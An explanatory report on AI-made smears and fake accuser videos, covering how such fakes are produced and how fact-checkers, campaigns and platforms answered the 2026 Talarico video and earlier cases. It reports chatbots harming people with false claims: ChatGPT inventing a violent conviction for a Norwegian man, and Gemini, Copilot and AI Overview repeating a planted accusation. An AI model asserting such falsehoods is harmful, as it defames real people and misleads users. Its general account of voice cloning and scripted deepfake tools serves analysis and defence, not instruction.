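# Reporting on AI-generated smears and fabricated accusations without spreading them

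## What a fabricated accusation is, and why answering it can spread it

A fabricated accusation is false content, made wholly or partly with AI, that alleges a specific wrong by a real person. It is one kind of synthetic smear, a term for any damaging AI-made falsehood about someone. Many are deepfakes, which are video, images or audio generated or altered with AI so that people seem to say or do things they never did. False accusers are an old problem, but almost anyone can now use AI to create one with a face and a voice, and a chatbot can produce an accusation that nobody intended.

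When someone is accused of a crime in a fake video that has three thousand views, a public denial will reach their colleagues, neighbours and followers, most of whom had heard nothing about it. If the person stays silent, the video's viewers have only the video to go on, and it may keep spreading. Writers on disinformation use the term amplification for bringing a false claim to people who would not otherwise have met it, including by correcting it. *Disinformation goes to Hollywood* (Phillips and Wardle, 2021) ranks amplification as the most immediate problem for journalists who cover falsehoods.

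Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the denial reaches half the original viewers, 1,500 people, and lowers each one's suspicion by one unit. Suppose it also reaches 20,000 people who knew nothing, and raises each one's suspicion by a tenth of a unit because they now connect the name with the crime. The denial removes 1,500 units of suspicion and adds 2,000, so it does harm overall, even though nearly everyone who read it believed it. But if the video was going to reach those 20,000 people a week later anyway, with nothing to contradict it, the same denial is well worth making. The decision therefore depends on how far the video would spread without a denial, which nobody knows on the first day, and on how much suspicion remains after a good denial, which researchers can try to measure.

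### How people make them, and what it costs

In one kind of fabricated accusation, the target appears to confess. An audio clip that circulated in Slovakia in September 2023 seemed to catch a journalist and a political leader plotting to rig an election. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, describes it in *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026). To make such a clip, a forger needs a small amount of recorded speech from the target and a typed script. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned forty voices from about four minutes of recordings each, using a consumer tool from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. Listeners had trouble telling the clones from real people.

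Cloning a voice is cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a cloning subscription costs as little as $5 a month. It also reports that a man earned $150 for making a fake call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. In the paper's tests, listeners who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time.

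Another form of fabricated accusation shows a witness accusing the target, who never appears. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) describe making one for an experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They used the commercial tool Synthesia to train an AI model on real footage of an actor, then gave it a script. In the resulting clip, which runs under a minute, a woman tells a podcast that she saw a local politician drive away from a crash. Both the crash and the politician were fictional. This method needs no recording of the target, so a person who has never been on camera is as easy to accuse as a celebrity.

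The forger can invent the witness, as the psychologists did, or impersonate a real person. In one video, someone impersonated a former pupil of James Talarico, then the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) exposed it the next day. Fake witnesses have also reached the courts. In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a civil case after finding that a videotaped witness was a deepfake (CU Boulder, 2025).

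Deepfakes have been quick and cheap to make for some time. In March 2023, it took "a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake," according to an MPR News headline. By late 2025, a reporter using Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, could produce false police footage of an arrest in under a minute, according to CU Boulder. Toolmakers restrict what users can generate, but unevenly. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. CJR, the university's journalism review, reported almost no limits on Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and tight ones on Sora.

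A chatbot can fabricate an accusation without anyone setting out to forge one. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it described his conviction for a violent crime that never took place. The answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the privacy organisation that filed a complaint on his behalf. A language model builds its answer by predicting one likely word after another, so it can produce a fluent biography of a little-known person whether or not it has any facts about them. The false accusation costs nothing to produce and appears privately to one reader at a time, so the accused may never find out.

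### Who can answer, and whom the answer reaches

The target can answer a fake most directly but usually knows least about who has seen it. RSF says that journalists whose faces appear in deepfake scams tend to hear of it from relatives, viewers or angry strangers. In *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026), it advises them to warn the public in a clear, factual message, hand their accounts to someone trusted, save time-stamped copies and report the content to the platform. RSF also wants press coverage, arguing that each public case gives researchers and lawmakers something to work with. That is a fair argument, but coverage mostly benefits future targets, while the current one bears the risk of spreading the fake further. The advice is also for journalists, who already have an audience. A private person may do better to answer only those likely to have seen the video, such as an employer or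 the people commenting under it. Saying nothing is also risky, because some viewers will take silence as an admission.

A news organisation reaches far more people than the target can, so its report can correct a false accusation more widely but can also spread it further. Kwan (2019), in *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, a guide for newsrooms, writes that a false accusation people have shared five times is less newsworthy than one they have shared 5,000 times, however outrageous the charge. This is the reason for strategic silence, which means deliberately not reporting a claim, to deny it an audience, until it passes its tipping point and has spread beyond the community where it began. The Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) at the University of Wisconsin hosts similar advice. The drawback of silence is that it leaves a data void, a subject on which little reliable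 information exists yet, so searches and chatbots return whatever is there. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the Talarico claim, it found no matching reports from established outlets, and a voter who ran the same search that day would have found no help in judging it.

Platforms are better placed than either to correct a falsehood without amplifying it, because a label on a video reaches only the people who come across that video. They can also remove the file or, in principle, notify the accounts that watched it. But their staff first have to establish that the video is fake, they need a rule to apply, and a label on one site does nothing about copies on another. The Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Distorted Reality* recounts that Facebook had no specific policy on AI-made audio when the Slovak clip appeared, and that the clip kept circulating. Saying nothing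 harms a platform much less than it harms the target. A story carried by Space Daily in January 2026 reports that when the news agency AFP asked about AI-made falsehoods that had spread after a shooting, X offered no immediate comment and xAI, which makes Grok, sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

An AI company whose chatbot made the accusation may have records of exactly who received the false statement, which no other party can know, so it could in theory correct the matter privately. A public correction would repeat the person's name alongside the crime on a web page that other chatbots can read. Changing the system is not simple either. According to noyb, OpenAI responded to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth by arguing that it could block the information on certain prompts but could not correct it. The company also shows users a notice that ChatGPT can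 make mistakes.

Courts may not accept that as enough. A Munich court has treated Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a conservative activist sue Google over serious false allegations by Bard, an earlier chatbot. The ruling settles only that the case can proceed (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). The activist also claims, with the chatbot as his source, that Google built a bias against him into the model. The judge declined to dismiss that theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

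### Why an accusation is harder to deny than other falsehoods

A fabricated accusation is harder to disprove than a false closing time for a polling station, which anyone can check against the official one. No record exists of an event that did not happen, so the accused has to prove a negative, and if the accusation gives only a year and a town, they have no specific day to find an alibi for. Proving that a video of a supposed witness is fake discredits the testimony, but viewers can still believe the event took place. If the forger impersonated a real person, that person can at least come forward and say so, but nobody can do this if the witness was invented.

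A fabricated accusation also stays in people's minds. Spearing and colleagues point out that makers of deepfakes can exploit people's bias towards negative and novel stories, and an accusation is usually both. A denial has to repeat the accusation. Kwan cites an estimate that 59% of links on Twitter got no clicks, which means that many people read only the headline. If the headline reports that someone denies a crime, those people still see that person's name next to the crime.

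Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" when a false claim keeps shaping people's judgements after they learn it is false. In the car crash experiment, people who had read a warning about the deepfake still rated the politician guiltier than people who never saw the deepfake. Spearing and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had shown that a correction often eliminates the effect of false statements about a person's character. They suggest that an accusation about a particular incident fills a gap in a story. Without the accusation, people don't know who was driving, so they go back to the only answer they had. If that is right, a denial should work better when it includes another account of what happened, but someone accused of an entirely invented crime has no other account to give.

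Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have come across it. The *Washington Post* did this in 2019 when it showed a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, beside the original. Prebunking means warning people about a claim or a manipulation technique before they come across it. For example, a campaign would be prebunking if it told its supporters to expect fake whistleblowers in the last week before a vote.

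Warnings can also be specific or generic. A specific warning identifies one item as fake, like the notice that Spearing and colleagues showed immediately before their video. A generic warning, such as a banner stating that some clips on a site are AI-made, doesn't identify which ones. Spearing and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that generic warnings do little or nothing to help people spot deepfakes and often lower their trust in everything, including true reports.

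That loss of trust makes it easier for guilty people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a real recording of a bribe, for example, can say that the voice is a clone. Listeners may struggle to refute this, since Barrington and colleagues found that people correctly judged a genuine voice to be real only about 67% of the time. The innocent target of a deepfake has to make the same denial, and a public that has learned to doubt liars may doubt the target too.

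### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A case report can show who posted a fake, who answered and in what order, but not what would have happened otherwise. The Slovak clip went viral despite a media blackout on the eve of the election, and nobody can know how that week would have gone with a quick rebuttal, or without the clip. Collections of cases are also biased, because fakes that died out when everyone ignored them are the least likely to be counted, so cases where silence worked tend to be missing. RSF counted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, and calls that only the visible part of the problem. Newsroom guidance draws largely on reported cases. Kwan's figures of five shares and 5,000 shares illustrate a judgement, and she says the tipping point varies with the country and the situation.

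Spearing and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people in Britain to see a video accusing a fictional politician, the same video with a warning, or no video. Differences in how guilty the groups rated him can therefore be attributed to the video and the warning. The gap between the warned viewers and those who saw no video is an estimate of the suspicion that remains despite the warning. However, participants were doing an eight-minute paid task, and the warning stood alone on the screen for at least five seconds. The researchers expect real labels, which people easily miss, to work less well. Participants also did not decide whether to watch the video or share it, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many new people a denial would expose to the accusation.

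View counts bear on that, up to a point. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found 4.24 million views for four AI-made falsehoods about the shooting that AFP asked X about. The figure measures exposure, but one person may account for several views, and some viewers will have laughed at the clip or shared it as an example of a fake. The count may also be high on the day a target has to decide because people have inflated it, a problem Kwan raises about "trending" lists.

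Tests of chatbots and image generators record what a system did with particular requests on a particular day. They can compare different companies' products, as the Tow Center did, but they go out of date quickly. The false story about the Norwegian man stopped appearing after OpenAI made ChatGPT search the web when users asked who someone was. noyb's lawyers could not establish whether the story was still in the model.

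## The fake accuser video against James Talarico in October 2026

James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, was running against the Republican Ken Paxton for a Senate seat in Texas. The race was close and could have decided which party controlled the Senate. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened, someone posted two videos on X in which a man accused Talarico of sexual misconduct when Talarico was a schoolteacher. The man gave the name of a real former pupil, who said the next day that he was not the man in the videos.

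Fact-checkers, researchers, a platform, a campaign, the impersonated man and a news agency all responded to the fake video within eight days, in quite different ways.

### The first two days

NewsGuard reported that X listed the account as created in September, weeks before the post, with Romania as the sign-up country. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, repeated this on 22 October in an article that the education writer Diane Ravitch copied to her blog (Ravitch, 2026). Shalev (2026) writes in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, an issue of a partisan newsletter, that the account used the real man's name and photo. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and this post's number gives 10:10 a.m. in Texas on Tuesday 20 October. Shalev writes that fifteen bots shared the post at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then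 picked it up.

The forger built the story on true details. Talarico taught English at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013, and the real man had been his student. A voter who looked up Talarico's career would have found those details correct and might have believed the rest.

The first fact-checks came on Wednesday 21 October. Lead Stories telephoned the real man and ran both clips through a commercial detector, which scored them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Its staff also noticed that the lip movements did not match the sound and that the body stayed oddly still. Just after 1 p.m. in Texas, about 27 hours after the post, they searched the news for "former student" and "video" and found nothing from established outlets, though they could have missed an article that used other words. NewsGuard had published its own report by 1:45 p.m.

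The same day, Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, judged with high confidence that Storm-1516 had made the videos and that they were very likely deepfakes. Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russia-linked operation that spreads fake whistleblower and witness videos. In 2024 it aimed a similar false accusation at Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. YAC News (2026), an activist site, reports that Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reached the same conclusion as Graphika. Darren Linvill, a Clemson professor, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News.

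This evidence concerns habits and networks, so it suggests who probably made the video but doesn't show who ordered it. It also can't settle whether the accusation is true, because a hostile government could also publicise a real one. Readers therefore needed to know that the accuser was fake, as well as about the likely link to Russia.

X was slower to act. Lead Stories linked to a web archive copy of the post saved at 11:54 a.m. Texas time on 21 October, so the post was apparently still up nearly 26 hours after it appeared. X had suspended the account by 22 October, but PolitiFact noted that others had already shared the claim. On 27 October AP could still find copies of this video or of a later one about another candidate, some with hundreds of shares.

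### How many views it had

The published figures differ:

- Shalev gave more than 500,000 views by Wednesday 21 October.
- Alethea, a threat-intelligence company, told the *New York Times* that the videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to YAC News.
- On 22 October the *San Antonio Current* put the total at close to a million, citing the *Times* (Koithan, 2026, *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*).
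- On 3 November the newsletter gave more than 1.3 million (Shalev, 2026, *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*).

All four figures could be correct if they were taken at different times as the total rose. They may also differ in whether they cover one video or both and whether they include copies. None of them is a count of people, and the bots that shared the post may have added to the total.

About two-thirds of the video's views came in the first 24 hours, if the first-day and final figures measure the same thing. Lead Stories ran its news search after that, so fact-checkers did not bring the video most of its audience. By the time they published, an account with 185,000 followers had also spread the claim well beyond the bots that first pushed it, so the case for strategic silence was weak. Silence might still have been right on Tuesday morning, but few journalists are likely to have known about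 the video then.

### What Google's and Microsoft's AI tools answered

On the morning of 21 October, when the post was almost a day old, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the results in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November.

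Brandt's explanation is a data void. That morning, a chatbot searching the web could find the post and copies of it, but little or nothing to contradict them. Newspapers don't report that nobody has accused a candidate of a crime, so a false accusation goes largely unchallenged until the first fact-check appears. Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the planted material, but companies do not retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots more likely found the claim through live searches. If so, a published rebuttal could start to change their answers within hours.

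The claim's novelty probably mattered a great deal, since chatbots had mostly debunked foreign falsehoods in an August test by NPR and NewsGuard (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

Brandt also argues that the chatbots helped the operation reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The evidence does not support that. NewsGuard's staff typed the questions, and nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many voters asked anything similar or what answers they got. Someone who asks whether Talarico has faced a particular accusation has usually heard about it already. The chatbot harms that person in a different way, by seeming to confirm a rumour they were trying to check.

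In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft had also acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can be "incomplete, contested". Neither company answered NewsGuard's requests for comment. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when reliable information on a subject is scarce, as many search engines do. In this case, a chatbot would have told users that it had found an unverified post from a new account and no news reports.

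### What the impersonated man said, and what the campaign said

The most useful answer came from the real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he had watched the video, that it was not him, and that it was "very bad AI". That discredited the witness, and Lead Stories then asked about the accusation itself. Asked whether Talarico had ever done anything of the kind to him, he replied, "No, not at all. Not even close." He called Talarico a great teacher and said he had never seen him behave strangely towards any other pupil. His explanation for the forgery was that someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook account.

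His second answer matters more than his first, because exposing a fake witness does not show that nothing happened. The supposed victim was alive and reachable, and he denied the event itself. The same denial from Talarico would have been less convincing, because voters expect an accused politician to deny everything.

In its headline, Lead Stories named the man who gave the denial, and it also linked to his Facebook profile. This made a private person whose identity had been stolen easier to find. A fact-checker could have confirmed his identity and reported his words without doing either. The accusers' account already carried his name, which weakens the objection, but readers of the fact-check did not need it.

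Lead Stories contacted Talarico's campaign on 21 October and got no immediate reply. By 22 October his spokesperson, JT Ennis, had emailed a statement to PolitiFact, and AP quoted the same words five days later. Ennis said that "the most powerful people in the world" could not beat Talarico with the truth, and so were "slandering him with AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" to protect a corrupt political system.

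The statement named the technology and hinted at a foreign source, but it left out the accusation, the video, the supposed witness, Russia and Storm-1516. It also didn't include a direct denial, although "slandering" implies one. Leaving out the accusation was sensible because newspapers would print the statement for many people who had never heard of the video.

Ennis's response was much less useful to people who had watched the video. They already knew the accusation and wanted to know whether it was true, but Ennis gave them a motive for the lie rather than a reason to think the accusation was false. The best reason was that the former pupil had denied everything to Lead Stories the day before. The campaign could have cited this denial without repeating the accusation, for example by saying that the man shown in the video had confirmed it was fake and had spoken well of his former teacher.

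The reference to the world's most powerful people was also unclear. Researchers had attributed the video to a Russian operation, but a reader could easily think Ennis meant Talarico's wealthy opponents in the United States. That may have pleased supporters, but it gave Republicans who doubted the video a reason to dismiss the statement as campaigning. The timing is harder to criticise, because the campaign would have had no fact-check or interview to cite on Tuesday and had both by Wednesday evening. Still, a short reply to Lead Stories on Wednesday would have appeared on one of the first pages that searchers and chatbots could find.

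### The fake newscast about Sherrod Brown

Six days after the Talarico videos, an X account posted a fake news clip about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It looked like a one-minute report from Cleveland's Channel 19, in which a newsreader said that former members of Brown's staff had accused him of sexual misconduct. The forger had taken the opening seconds of a real broadcast from 21 October, which was about a different politician, and added an AI-generated voice. The time and temperature in the corner of the screen still matched the original.

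According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), the first account posted the clip at 6:58 p.m. UTC on 26 October. The Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, attributed it to Storm-1516 that same day, at 10:16 p.m. UTC judging by its post's identification number. Another X account shared the video at 2:35 a.m. UTC on 27 October, repeating its accusation as fact more than four hours after researchers had exposed it. NewsGuard published its report on 27 October, and X suspended the original account.

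Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, told AP that the newscast was a "fairly low-tech fake", whereas the Talarico video was probably AI-generated. Lead Stories used a detector that scored a nine-second sample at 88.4% for AI speech. But a fake newscast is easier to check than a fake witness, since anyone can look at the station's website. Lead Stories did so and found no such story.

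The Brown clip showed pictures of a former intern and other former staff. The intern told AP that any claims the clip attributed to her were "completely made up", and that it damaged her reputation as well as Brown's. Her denial settles what the clip attributed to her but does not cover the other women in it, so when a forger names several accusers, the accused needs a denial from each. YAC News counted three Democratic Senate candidates among the operation's targets by 2 November.

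### How the reports worded the charge

Lead Stories kept the Talarico accusation out of its headline, but the article quoted the post word for word and embedded it with the clip. It also linked to the archived copy, which stayed online after X suspended the account. Its article on Brown put the accusation in the headline and transcribed the whole clip, including graphic details and the name of a former employee presented as a victim.

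Quoting the clip's exact words can help people who have seen it find the fact-check through a search engine, and it lets readers confirm that the fact-checker examined the right video. But a general description in the headline and first lines could have served the same purpose. The case against the Brown clip was based on the synthetic voice, the reused footage and the station's website, and the graphic passages added nothing to it.

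PolitiFact took a middle course by attributing the Talarico video to a Russian disinformation group in its headline, calling the content a "baseless claim", and describing the charge in the article in two general words. But a careful editor has little control over how others present an article. When Ravitch reposted this one on her blog, she wrote a new headline that replaced "baseless claim" with a blunt label for the alleged offence. She was defending Talarico, but her headline still put that label next to his name.

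AP published its first version on the evening of 27 October, a week after the Talarico post and a day after the Brown one (95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026)). In that version, AP did not state either accusation. It described the Talarico video as a "direct-to-camera confessional from a former student" and the Brown video as a fake newscast with a picture of a former intern. AP called the videos disinformation and mentioned the likely link to Russia in the first sentence, so even readers who stopped there learned that the videos were false.

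Of these approaches, AP's suits a national audience best, because most of its readers had probably not seen either video. It still carries some risk, since a reader told only that a former student made a "confessional" may imagine what it contained or go looking for the clip. AP also quoted the Brown intern's denial but not that of the former pupil imitated in the Talarico video. On that video, its readers had only the campaign's word and an expert's opinion. Adding one sentence about the former pupil's denial would have strengthened the story without stating the charge.

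### How US agencies responded

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had publicly identified some videos as Russian disinformation in earlier election cycles, did not respond to AP's request for comment. The Russian Embassy, which has denied election interference in the past, did not immediately respond. Shalev looked for statements from CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence that named Russia, and had found none by the night of 2 November, the eve of the election.

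The closest thing to an official statement came from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on their chambers' intelligence committees. They told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress (Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026)). Shalev reports that they had just left a classified briefing and that Warner named Talarico as one of the targets of AI ads.

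Warner and Himes are Democrats, as were the targets, so a sceptical Republican had no reason to treat their account as neutral. An agency that confirmed the attribution could have said the video was foreign and fake without describing its content, and local newspapers could have quoted the agency. Without such a statement, journalists relied on private companies and university researchers. Those researchers worked quickly and agreed with one another, but few voters would have heard of them.

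### The election result

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Neither that result nor the result in Texas shows what effect the video had there, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without it.

One problem with measuring the video's effect is that the effect was probably small. Suppose that 200,000 of its viewers were Texans who went on to vote, and that it moved one in fifty of them from Talarico to Paxton. Those 4,000 voters would change the margin by 8,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point in an election with eight million votes, roughly the turnout in Texas in the 2022 midterms. Polls often miss by several points, so nobody could detect such a shift by comparing polls with the count, although it could still decide an extremely close race.

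The video was also only one of many things that may have influenced voters. A conservative nonprofit had been attacking Talarico with AI-generated ads since at least June (Tuquero, 2026, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*). A separate false rumour spread in October through 605 copied or nearly identical X posts, though the analysis that counted them found no independent proof of coordination (IBTimes UK, 2026, *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal*). *Ken Paxton's 'October Surprises' Are Pure Disinformation* (Monacelli, 2026) describes other false stories in the last weeks of the race and a deceptive mail campaign. The fact-checks and the coverage of Russian interference may also have moved votes, perhaps towards Talarico, and the vote count reflects only the combined effect.

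A Texan who saw the video on Tuesday and voted early that afternoon could not change the ballot after reading Wednesday's fact-checks. Comparing early ballots with later ones would not isolate the video's effect, because people who vote early differ from those who wait. Surveying the same voters before and after 20 October, and asking whether they had seen the video, would come closer. But the people who came across it on X may already have been leaning away from Talarico.

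## Four earlier incidents and the responses to them

The Talarico video repeated a method used in the 2024 presidential election, when a man posed as a former pupil of Tim Walz. Walz had the support of a national campaign, and US intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia within a week. The targets of three other fakes, in Slovakia, Maryland and Northern Ireland, had much less help.

### Tim Walz, October 2024

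Just after noon on Wednesday 16 October 2024, an X account posted a four-minute video in which a man accused Walz of sexual misconduct as a schoolteacher in the 1990s. The man gave the name of a real former student. The Washington Post's *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student making false claim* (2024) traced the real man to Hawaii, where he showed reporters his driving licence and said he had never met Walz. The impostor named the right school but described a divorce between the student's parents that never happened.

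CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* counted at least four such claims about Walz in October. An anonymous man made the earliest on a livestream on 5 October. According to Wired (2024), it didn't spread widely until a week later, when an X account posted a clip that drew more than 800,000 views.

The video of the supposed pupil also attracted little attention for several hours. Then an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory shared it. The Post found from archived copies that the account's post got more than 5.4 million views in the 22 hours before the account deleted it. Wired reported 4.3 million, perhaps from an earlier copy. Not responding could have limited the video's spread only in those first few hours, when hardly anyone in a position to answer it probably knew about it.

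The first to respond were X users, some of whom compared the man in the video with photographs of the real former pupil on the day of the post and concluded that he was someone else. Check Your Fact (2024), a fact-checking site, published its verdict on 18 October, when the video had more than four million views. The headline was phrased as a question about whether a former student had accused Walz, so people who read only the headline saw the accusation without the verdict. The article also reprinted an X post about hardships in the real man's later life, which readers didn't need to see that the faces were different.

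Walz's campaign said nothing publicly about the video at this stage, and a spokesperson declined to comment when PolitiFact (2024) asked about a related false claim that week. Privately, a senior aide contacted the impersonated man and told him that the campaign already knew he wasn't the person in the video. The public first heard from the real man on 21 October, when the Post published its interview. For the five days before that, voters who wondered about the video had only photo comparisons and expert opinions.

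The official response came on 22 October. Intelligence analysts had spent the weekend examining the material, according to Nakamura (2024). *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, blamed Russian influence actors for "inauthentic content claiming illegal activity" by the Democratic vice-presidential candidate earlier in his career. An official also told reporters that Russian operatives used "staged direct-to-camera" videos (Michigan Public, 2024). ODNI's wording, which omits Walz's name, is a good model because people who have seen the video can identify it, while everyone else learns very little about it.

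Researchers had already pointed to Storm-1516. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Wired there was "little doubt" about its involvement, partly because the operation routinely creates an account to publish a story, which other networks then spread. After the officials spoke, a campaign spokesperson condemned foreign interference "in the strongest terms," according to Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024). Her statement did not repeat the accusation, and neither did the Talarico campaign's response two years later.

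Experts agreed that the video was false long before they agreed on how it was made. Check Your Fact reported that the audio was AI-made, citing a forensics expert at the University of Notre Dame and a scan by TrueMedia, a nonprofit that built a deepfake detector. Wired ran several detectors and concluded that the video was AI-made. But Hany Farid's team found no evidence of generative AI. Farid thought a real man was posing as the pupil in a "cheap fake", a deception that needs no AI, and he attributed the distortions around the man's mouth to file compression. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo also found no clear sign of AI. Oren Etzioni, TrueMedia's founder, told the Post that the footage was probably real and the sound altered.

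*Deepfake or cheapfake?* (Williams, 2024) quoted a lecturer in New Zealand who still thought the video was probably a deepfake because the man's upper and lower teeth seemed to merge, but who said the low resolution made it hard to be sure. By November, *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (Tuquero, 2024) described the man as an apparent actor and reported Linvill's evidence that Storm-1516 had used West African actors before.

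In December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which it linked to Russian military intelligence. The department's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, states that the organisation "manipulated a video" to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate. That could describe a deepfake or, more likely, a real recording with an altered voice, since the specialists who examined the face and lip movements most closely found no sign of AI.

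Answering an accusation by calling it a deepfake is risky. If the video turns out to show a real actor, the denial looks wrong even though the accusation is still false. The real pupil's statement that he had never met Walz did not depend on how the video was made.

The video stayed online after it was exposed. X eventually labelled it as manipulated, but not every version carried the label. On Saturday 19 October, more than a hundred websites run by a former Florida police officer living in Moscow published a story that drew on the video. Walz and Kamala Harris lost the election, but Linvill thought Russian influence played "only a marginal role" in the result. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Tuquero that nobody could tell whether such campaigns change how people vote.

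### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, the fake recording of a plot to rig the vote began circulating on social networks and in chain emails. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, identifies the two voices as those of Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist. According to the International Press Institute (IPI), the video showed a still picture of the pair, with poor-quality sound and subtitles of their supposed words.

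Subtitles and bad sound may have helped the forger, because listeners expect a secret recording to sound bad and can follow the text without paying much attention to the voices. The fake also needed no witness, so only the two accused could deny the conversation. In the Walz case, the supposed accuser could say that he had never made the accusation.

Both denied it immediately, according to IPI, and several fact-checking organisations confirmed that the video was fake. Nobody has published a count of how many people had heard it by then. The denials came during a legally required silence before the vote, when Slovak news organisations could not cover the campaign as usual. Private citizens and politicians had more freedom. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that a former president of the Supreme Court posted a link to the recording on Telegram, where he had more than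 10,000 followers. A newsroom that stays silent during such a blackout is following a rule that applies whether or not the claim has passed its tipping point.

Šimečka's party came second to Smer, led by Robert Fico, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. The Dial's article stated this as fact. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key part by rousing disenchanted voters, but it calls its analysis speculative because little data was available in early 2024.

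De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, are more sceptical. They point to conditions that made Slovak voters particularly susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation, and to politicians' role in spreading it. They also note the use of encrypted messaging apps, which makes the recording's effect harder to estimate because outsiders cannot count what people forward in private.

The size of the audience therefore matters, but estimates vary widely. Kőváry Sólymos wrote that tens of thousands of people heard the conversation. In *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger to US elections*, Savoia refers to millions of listeners, but that figure also covers a second fake in which Šimečka promised to raise the price of beer.

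Smer won by about five percentage points, or roughly 150,000 votes. Suppose 100,000 people heard the recording, which is more than "tens of thousands". Each listener who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer would change the margin by two votes, so about three-quarters of them would have had to switch to account for all of it. That isn't plausible, particularly as many people who followed the accounts that shared the recording would never have voted for Šimečka. If the recording only brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home, even 100,000 new Smer voters would not have been enough.

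The recording probably didn't decide who came first. Even if a million people had heard it, about 7 or 8% of them would have had to switch their votes, which is a lot for one clip in two days. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Slovak governments are coalitions and a few seats can change which parties can form one.

### A school principal in Maryland, 2024

In January 2024, a recording appeared on social media in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police and prosecutors later said that the school's athletic director had generated it with AI. The principal was not a public figure and had no press office or fact-checkers to help him.

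The principal was the first to respond, and he said from the beginning that he believed the recording was fake, according to an Associated Press story that Value the Markets reposted. He was telling the truth, but a principal who had really made those remarks might well have said the same. A later section describes experiments on denials of that kind. Listeners had no independent way to check his denial, because the voice sounded like his and nobody else was available to contradict the recording.

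Meanwhile, angry callers flooded the school and hateful messages piled up on social media. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reported that police patrolled the principal's home because of threats and that he temporarily lost his post. No published figure shows how many people had heard the recording when he first denied it. A national total would be a poor measure of the harm anyway, because a few thousand listeners, a tiny audience in a Senate race, could include nearly every parent and colleague the principal dealt with.

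About three months passed before police announced, on 25 April, that the recording was fake and that they had arrested the athletic director. Investigators need time to test a recording and trace its source, and a hasty verdict could be wrong. But while they work, an employer can tell parents that nobody has established whether the recording is genuine and that the person accused denies making the remarks. That would not clear an innocent principal, but it would give people a reason to wait before condemning him.

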